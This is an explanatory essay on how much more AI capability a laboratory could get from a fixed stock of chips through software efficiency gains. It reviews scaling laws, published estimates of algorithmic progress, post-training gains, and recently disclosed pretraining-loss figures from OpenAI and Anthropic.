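# How much more capability an AI laboratory could get from the chips it already has

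## Fixed hardware, effective compute and headroom

An AI laboratory can make its systems more capable by using more computing power or by getting more out of what it already uses. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) counts nearly everything except the raw hardware as software: the design of the network, the training algorithm, the data, later fine-tuning, and the prompts and tools around a finished model. Software progress, in this sense, is any improvement in AI that does not come from more computing power.

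If a laboratory's chip deliveries stopped today, it would still have its chips, its researchers, and whatever improvements those researchers or their AI systems could find. The halt would be a major interruption, because the leading developers have relied heavily on growth in computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. Both companies rent almost all of their chips from cloud providers, so for them a halt would mean that the rented stock stops growing.

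### What the chips do

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual reference chip, has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second (about 2×10^15 FLOP per second) with 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It runs at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Quantities this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, 3 OOMs are a factor of 1,000, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an OOM.

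An AI laboratory uses its chips to train models, to test research ideas in experiments (usually on smaller models, before committing to a large run), and to run finished models. At present, finished models mostly serve customers, but this third use would also include running automated researchers, which are AI systems that can do the work of a human AI researcher without help.

Training the final model can be a small part of a laboratory's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for other work, such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The share spent on serving customers differs between companies. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third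 of it went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Experiments take so many chips because ideas are easy to come up with and most have to be tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and experiment compute as inputs that limit each other, since a lab needs chips to learn which ideas work and needs ideas to have experiments worth running.

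### From prediction loss to effective compute

More training compute makes a better model, and the relation is clearest in pretraining, the long opening phase in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not capture the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. But researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends.

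In its simplest form, the scaling law for loss is

loss = E + k·C^(−a)

where C is training compute and k and a are positive constants that researchers fit to data. E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes that part of the loss. Fuller versions have one shrinking term for the number of parameters in the model (N) and another for the amount of training data (D). Physical compute is roughly 6ND, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* has it, and if a laboratory always splits its compute in the best way between a larger model and more data, the two terms collapse into the single term in C.

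The exponent a is small, so reducing the loss through compute alone takes large increases in compute. If a is 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, ten times more compute leaves 71% of the reducible loss (the part above E), and a thousand times more still leaves 35%.

Now let someone find a better method. If the old method needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5×10^25, the efficiency gain is 4: the old method would need four times as much training compute to match the new one. The laboratory can take the gain as a saving, or it can run the new method on the full 10^26 FLOP and get the model that the old method would have produced with 4×10^26. That last number is the effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Writing g for the gain, the law becomes

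loss = E + k·(g·C)^(−a)

and it makes no difference to the loss whether a factor of four comes from g or from C. A later improvement worth a factor of 2.5, if it works equally well on top of the earlier one, brings g to 10, or one OOM.

Because a is small, modest changes in loss correspond to large efficiency gains. With a = 0.15, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% at the same compute counts as doubling effective compute. A reported gain of 1,000× therefore reflects a much smaller proportional change in loss.

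OpenAI has already used this idea to track how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls the same quantity "compute-equivalent gain". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an algorithmic multiplier that plays the same role as g, and it separates experiment compute from training compute. This separation is useful when the stock of chips is fixed, because a chip used to test ideas this month adds nothing to C but may raise g later.

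Effective compute always needs a baseline, a stated year or method against which g equals 1. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, warns that the measure assumes a new method shifts the whole curve of capability against compute by the same factor. Some methods change the slope instead. These scale-dependent algorithms might be worth 5× in a small run and 50× in a large one, so a single number for the efficiency gain means little without the size of the run.

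The same essay makes an exception for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Distillation can make an existing level of capability reachable with far less compute. It does not by itself take a laboratory past its best model, because the small model needs a better one to learn from. The size of an efficiency gain from distillation therefore overstates how much it helps a laboratory go further on the same chips.

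Some improvements also have no obvious equivalent in compute, such as when OpenAI turned a model that continued text into one that could hold a conversation. Forethought's convention is to count an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This is reasonable but leaves a good deal to judgement.

### Rate, headroom and returns

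Discussions of software progress often run together three quantities that can vary independently.

The rate is how fast efficiency rises, usually expressed as a multiple per year. Headroom is the distance, in OOMs of effective compute, between present methods and the best possible methods on the same chips. The point where headroom reaches zero is the effective limit, or ceiling. The rate does not indicate how much headroom remains. If 6 OOMs remained (an illustrative number), a laboratory that gained 10× a year would use them up in six years, and one that gained 3× a year would take between twelve and thirteen. If only 1 OOM remained, the faster laboratory would use it up in one year.

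Returns to research effort, usually written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Two laboratories can improve at the same rate but have different returns. Suppose both double their efficiency every year, but cumulative research effort doubles each year at the first and has to quadruple at the second. Then r is 1 at the first and 0.5 at the second, and the second laboratory's progress will slow badly once it can no longer expand its research so quickly.

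Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers, as separate questions, whether progress would accelerate and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. The answers interact because, if progress accelerates at all, more distant limits give it longer to do so, which raises its top speed as well as the total gain.

### An invented laboratory

Concrete numbers help, so consider an invented laboratory with one million chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. Real workloads never reach the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a workload does achieve is its utilisation, and the invented laboratory manages 40%, the same figure that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes. The stock then delivers

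10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4×10^20 FLOP per second,

which comes to about 3.5×10^25 FLOP a day and 10^27 a month.

The size is realistic, if a little dated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, just under a million at Meta's frontier laboratory and about 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, and the leading laboratories have bought or rented many more chips since.

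A laboratory can make a training run larger without adding chips. If the hypothetical laboratory gives a tenth of its chips to one run for 100 days, the run gets about 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Using every chip would raise that to 3.5×10^27, a full OOM more, without any new discovery. But the laboratory can make that switch only once, and it has no chips for experiments or customers while the run lasts. Extending the run to 1,000 days would add another OOM, but the laboratory would wait almost three years for a model that relies on old methods. Reallocation and longer runs could add perhaps one or two OOMs in total, and any further gain has to come from software.

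### The argument for large gains on fixed chips

The case that such a laboratory could still go very far has five premises:

1. Efficiency has been rising several-fold a year.
2. It would keep rising without larger training runs.
3. The ceiling is far off.
4. Automated researchers can make the discoveries without more chips.
5. The gains feed back strongly enough to use much of the headroom.

Past efficiency gains alone do not show what would happen on fixed hardware, because laboratories were also buying chips as fast as they could during those years. This is a serious concern because some algorithms give larger efficiency gains at larger scales. If researchers had invented one such algorithm long ago and training runs had grown every year since, measured efficiency would have risen each year without further invention, and it would stop rising when the runs stopped growing. The argument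 therefore depends on the separate claim that efficiency would keep improving at a constant scale.

A better research process can bring large gains on fixed hardware only if present methods are far from the best possible. If they are already within an order of magnitude or so, a better process only gets the laboratory to that limit sooner.

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained an automated researcher could afterwards run a very large number of copies. This would sharply increase the supply of research labour but not the number of chips available for experiments, which might even fall because the copies also need chips. Forethought treats the fixed supply of experiment compute as one of two main obstacles to rapid progress on fixed hardware (the other is the months it takes to train each new generation). The main question is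 whether more and better thinking can make up for limited experiment compute, by helping researchers choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Feedback determines whether software progress on fixed chips is a one-off burst or continues. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, who then look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If the extra research capacity outpaces the growing difficulty, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the one before. Otherwise the doublings slow down, and the laboratory may stall with most of its headroom unused.

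If all five premises held, a halt in chip deliveries would do little to hold back the most capable systems. Forethought concludes that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, on the same computing power. For the invented laboratory, a gain of 3 OOMs would make one month of its chips worth 10^30 FLOP with today's methods. To get that from hardware, it would need a billion chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which, combined with the count of OpenAI's chips, implies a world total of some 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. A billion chips would be dozens of times that. By Forethought's conversion, a gain of 3 OOMs is only about as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

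Efficiency gains would also affect policy, since many proposals for governing AI rely on hardware. Under these proposals, governments would track who holds chips, or require safety tests for any model whose training compute exceeds a threshold. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a training run at a thousandth of the threshold could produce a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover. Regulators would have to monitor the laboratories' research and the systems they use internally, as well as the chips. Forethought also expects that an explosion of progress through software alone would leave power strongly concentrated among those who already owned the chips and the algorithms, most likely in the United States.

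## The measured yearly rate of efficiency gain

The argument's first premise is that efficiency has been rising several-fold a year. A direct test would train models with older methods, such as those from 2020, using more and more compute until one matched a current model. Nobody does this at the frontier, because the run would cost many times what the current model cost. Researchers instead infer the rate from existing models. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of training compute, and a score that is comparable across several years. Laboratories often keep compute figures secret, and most benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two, so the datasets are small and the error bars are wide.

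### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The simplest method is to fix a level of capability and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used this method and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year.

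For language models the steps are:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 30 on some index.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and note its training compute.
3. Move forward in time and keep each model that reached the level with less compute than any before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line. The slope is the rate in OOMs a year.

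Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied these steps to models from 2023 to 2025 and scored them with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At a score of 30, the line runs through five models from December 2024 to September 2025 and falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, a gain of 17× a year. The yearly gain was about 9× at a score of 20, about 30,000× at 45, and about 2× at 50. The median across levels was 16×. Scher also averaged the slopes, using weights chosen by judgement, and got 57×, rounded to 60×.

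The figure of 30,000× a year is inflated because the line at capability level 45 starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that took a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but nobody made training ten times more efficient in that week. Dropping Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×, so the median is probably the safer figure.

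Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the same procedure as a check on their main estimate. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of around 10×, and they consider the method quite unreliable. In one of their examples, where the method fails, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. That pace implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million×.

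The choice of target level would matter even with good data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the AlexNet-style estimate can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Easy targets make progress look slow because even old methods soon reach them as compute grows.

A comparison of two well-matched models can be more persuasive than a fitted line. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train, by Scher's calculation. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed it with about 7.8×10^23 FLOP of training. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to about 47× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It generated about 60 million tokens (pieces of words) to complete the ten benchmarks, against 8.5 million for the older one, which offset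 some of the saving in training.

### Fitting a statistical model of compute, capability and time

The alternative is to write down how capability depends on compute and date, and to fit the constants to all the models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and data (D), and lets both become more effective as time passes:

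loss = E + A/(N·e^(μt))^α + B/(D·e^(νt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and μ and ν are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective. Since compute is roughly 6ND, better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(μ+ν) each year.

The fit used the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation on updated data gave a similar central estimate of about 3× per year, but a wider interval of 1.5× to 64×.

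People still quote this "3× a year" figure in debates about automated research, but it is now mostly of historical interest because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Compounding the rate over many years is also risky. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a 22,000× gain, yet no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000× gain.

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with a general capability score. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on the assumption that a model's benchmark score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed

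capability = k·ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k they needed models that share a recipe and differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave them an average k of 0.168. With k fixed they could work out b for every model, and among the most capable ones it rose by 0.297 a year.

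Reaching the same capability a year later therefore takes about one-sixth of the compute, because ln(C) can fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

The weakest part of this estimate is k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20, and the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12. If b rises by 0.3 a year, those values imply yearly gains of 4.5× and 12×. Including the uncertainty in b widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with known compute, and got a gain of only 2.7× a year (1.1× to 6.5×). That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute.

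### The problem of unequal laboratories

The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, which implies that all laboratories are equally good in any given year. This is clearly false, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the resulting error need not average out.

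Suppose the laboratories with the best methods use less data because they are already ahead, while weaker laboratories use a lot of data to keep up. Models trained on little data will then look surprisingly good. The fit will therefore underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, making the estimated rate too high. If the best laboratories also have the largest datasets, the estimate will be too low. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

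The evidence for a large bias comes from β, the exponent on data. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a β that is too small inflates the rate. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed and vary the data, but about 0.04 in the fit to released models, roughly a ninth as large. If selection explains the whole discrepancy, the estimated rate is about nine times too high.

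That factor applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple. The halving time would increase from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.7× to about 1.1×. Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons, including model size.

A gain of 1.1× a year is hard to reconcile with what small models can now do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as its GPT-3 from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute. Epoch AI used this trend to estimate how much compute would be needed to reach gpt-oss-20b's score, then divided that by the compute gpt-oss-20b used. The result is a gain of 2× to 5× a year, or between 30× and 3,000×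 over about five years.

The two models have equal compute, so the gap in their scores has to come from something else. The size of the gain is less certain. The methods used to build the GPT models on the curve also improved as the models grew, so the curve overstates how much compute alone contributed, which would understate the gain. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and may have learned from the output of larger models, neither of which GPT-3 could do.

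### Catching up, moving ahead and running more cheaply

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips needs to know how fast its best model would improve at constant compute. Lines through the models trained with the least compute measure how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls, which Scher calls catch-up progress. A laboratory that is catching up knows that the level is within reach, may have read how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's output. These advantages don't help a laboratory trying to pass its own best model. Anyone arguing for large gains on fixed chips should therefore heavily discount Scher's 16× to 60×.

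The 6× estimate from Ho and colleagues is closer to the rate the argument depends on. It follows the most capable models over time and excludes those known to be distilled. The exclusion is imperfect because it is often unclear from public information which models are distilled, but including the known ones changed the estimate only slightly, to 5×.

Some widely quoted figures are about the cost of running models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They fitted

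log(price) = β₀ + β₁·(performance) + β₂·t

with performance on a logistic scale, so that β₂ gives the change in price at constant performance. Prices fell by 5× to 10× a year.

Part of this fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so providers cannot charge much above cost. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they were left with about 3× a year. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this figure as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

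This matches the old figure of 3× a year for training, but mostly by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. When a model needs less compute to run, a laboratory can run more copies of it on the same chips, which will matter once the copies do research. That does not by itself produce a better model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best models has risen by 3× to 18× a year. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came alongside higher spending per run.

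| Estimate | Data | What gets cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining to a given loss | About 3× (1.5× to 64× on updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Training to a given capability | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Scher | Models from 2023–2025 | Catching up to a given index score | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) |
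| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices, April 2024 to November 2025 | Running at a given score | About 3× |

Anson Ho, who co-wrote both statistical studies, surveyed the training estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but Ho warned that the guess might change from day to day.

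Across that interval, the time needed to gain 3 OOMs ranges from ten years at 2× a year to less than two years at 50×. At 10×, it takes three years. "Several-fold a year" fairly describes the evidence, but it covers both a laboratory that could make up for its lost chip deliveries with software and one that the halt would badly affect.

### Post-training

Much of the recent progress has come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and other techniques that turn a text predictor into a useful system. Calculating an efficiency gain in this phase requires compute figures for both the old and new methods, but laboratories publish very little about their post-training compute. Most datasets leave it out, so a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning looks more efficient than it is.

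Epoch AI's survey includes two rough figures. Anthropic's safety policy gives an informal estimate of 3× a year without explaining the reasoning, and an older study of individual post-training techniques found that most were worth between 5× and 30×. The best-studied case is the reasoning model, which a laboratory trains to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) compared OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within the GPT family, then used it to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9× more pretraining compute to match o1. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, and for similar pairs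 of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gains ranged from 1× to 100× and centred on about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

The tenfold gain took little training, but about half of it came from letting the model think for longer. Ho and Berg could separate the two parts because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without extended thinking. With it, the model wrote 10 to 20 times more tokens. A company that rents extra chips can handle the extra tokens fairly easily, but on a fixed stock, the chips that generate them are unavailable for training or experiments.

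The gain also varies by task. Reasoning models did essentially no better than their predecessors on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and showed little improvement at creative writing or at working out where someone took a photograph. They gained most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, which provides a clear training signal.

It matters whether reasoning was a single 10× jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a jump and faster growth afterwards. On three of four measures, all of which lean towards mathematics and programming, the capabilities of reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those of earlier models. The fourth, a coding test with no outside tools and only five attempts per task, showed no acceleration. Laboratories were also using more compute for reinforcement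 learning and longer answers in this period, so capabilities rising twice as fast does not mean that efficiency improved twice as fast.

### What the gains consist of

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but Epoch AI points out that the two designs do not look nearly that different. DeepSeek-V3 activates only part of its network for each token and handles attention and word position in newer ways, changes far too small to explain a millionfold gain. One possible explanation is that the benefits of some algorithms depend on scale. Another is that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

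Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the second explanation by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe (the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and so on) and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest dataset was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 the datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by classifiers trained to pick out the text that improves a model most.

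Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, which would have been unfair because it depends on the text each model was trained on. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0× as much compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as using 3.7× as much.

The gains from better data and better recipes hardly depended on each other. If they multiply, the total is about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. A logarithmic scale is the fair way to divide credit for gains that multiply, and on that scale data accounts for about two thirds of the progress and recipes for the other third.

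This result also helps answer Whitfill's objection. Patel and Han set each method's compute themselves, so no laboratory's choices could bias the outcome. A rate of 1.9× is well above the 1.1× that a ninefold correction would imply, but well below 10×. Several things could account for the shortfall. The experiment left out post-training and private data, and it started in 2019, after the transformer (the network design behind all these models) had replaced older architectures. It also used runs about ten million times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP frontier run.

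Comparing training costs gives almost the same rate. The open project nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 for $73, whereas OpenAI paid roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes 6× of this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100× over seven years is again 1.9× a year. The paper suggests that 8× of it came from data, 5× from better learning algorithms, and 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware, but these figures are guesses. GPT-2 is also a very low target by current standards, and easy targets tend to give slow rates.

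Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year, including better use of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises the possibility of double counting. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone might well record their work as a 1.5× gain, but it only restores the utilisation lost in the expansion. If deliveries stop, there are no such losses to recover, and the engineers can only raise utilisation from its current level towards the 100% limit.

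The small scale of Patel and Han's experiment may have led it to overstate the benefit of better data. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot. Patel and Han suspect that a very large model can be given mediocre text along with good text and sort it out during training. Strict filtering could even harm a model of that size, because it would leave too little text and the model would have to train on it dozens of times. The experiment may also understate the benefit of work on model design. Much of that work has made large runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot detect a benefit that only appears in much larger runs.

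Evidence from industry also points to data. Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI takes up, notes that laboratories have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they want their models to do well. They pay a great deal for it. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion as of August 2025. A model trained on thousands of questions like those in a test will score well for its compute. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect better test performance rather than greater general capability, although Ho expects the true rate to be only a little lower, because models generalise to some extent.

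Distillation can appear to save a very large amount of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT on about 3% of the training compute, a gain of 30× to 40×. But that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. The same problem affects gains from synthetic data written by a larger model. Reductions in running costs also depend on larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3× yearly fall in prices to small models that learn from steadily improving large ones. This source of savings ends when the large models stop improving.

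Better data from other sources could still improve a laboratory's best model after chip deliveries stop. Experts can keep writing problems and solutions, and engineers can keep building practice environments for reinforcement learning, without new chips. Filtering internet text is more limited, because no comparably large new body of text is being produced and sorting the existing one better can only help so much. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can make up the difference. They do cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different mixtures and comparing the results. Each of those trials would take time on the same chips.

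## Prediction loss as a measure of progress inside the laboratories

Outsiders mostly judge progress by benchmark scores. Laboratories can also measure pretraining loss, even before a model has learned to follow instructions. They rarely publish it, but OpenAI released its figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December. At both laboratories, loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before. This looks like good evidence that efficiency is rising several-fold a year, though its strength depends on two constants that outsiders do not know and on how much larger the training runs became.

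### What the loss captures

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. The model processes text it was not trained on and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The loss, also called the log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it gave the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e^(−0.99), or 37%. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

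Unlike a benchmark, prediction loss has no perfect score for a model to reach, so it can still separate models after they have all passed the same exams. Its test data is also easier to keep out of training, whereas text from the internet often includes benchmark questions or close variants of them. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI instead measured loss on its own internal code, which it deliberately kept out of the training data.

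Loss also tends to predict what a model can do. Du (2024) found that it forecast performance on 12 varied datasets regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then they improved. A smooth fall in loss can therefore bring abrupt changes in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats prediction as the source of the intelligence that later training methods use. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki says OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

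A loss measures how well a model predicts a particular set of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of English and code rather than assume that a good score on one kind carried over to the rest. OpenAI's figures come from a single company's code. If newer models train on a larger share of code, they will do better on such a test without improving as much at anything else.

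The distortion may be small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of open-weight base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three correlated strongly. Individual datasets agreed less well, though, so the distortion could be larger when loss is measured on a single dataset such as OpenAI's codebase.

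### What reinforcement learning adds

More importantly, prediction loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

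机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's release, gives a fuller set of figures. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902), which would make it the better model, but it also had a lower capability score, 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

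Loss measures how well the base model predicts the next token, and later reinforcement learning does not change the base model's predictions.

Ivanov estimated how much progress does not show up in a loss curve, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted capability as a linear function of the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. Whether the same holds for the leading closed models is uncertain.

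A laboratory with a fixed set of chips could therefore make a good deal of progress even if its prediction loss stopped falling, though it would have to use some of those chips for reinforcement learning and for generating longer answers.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and of an unreleased internal model, all on the same set of held-out code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and the internal model 0.732.

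Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is four to ten, depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

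The first line is very flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. How fast the 2026 pace looks therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 2026 pace is less than three times that.

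Capability indices have no matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI relied more on one kind of progress (lower loss or better use of tokens) before 2026 and more on the other afterwards, total capability could have risen steadily. This is only a hypothesis, published as a research note, which gets less review than METR's reports.

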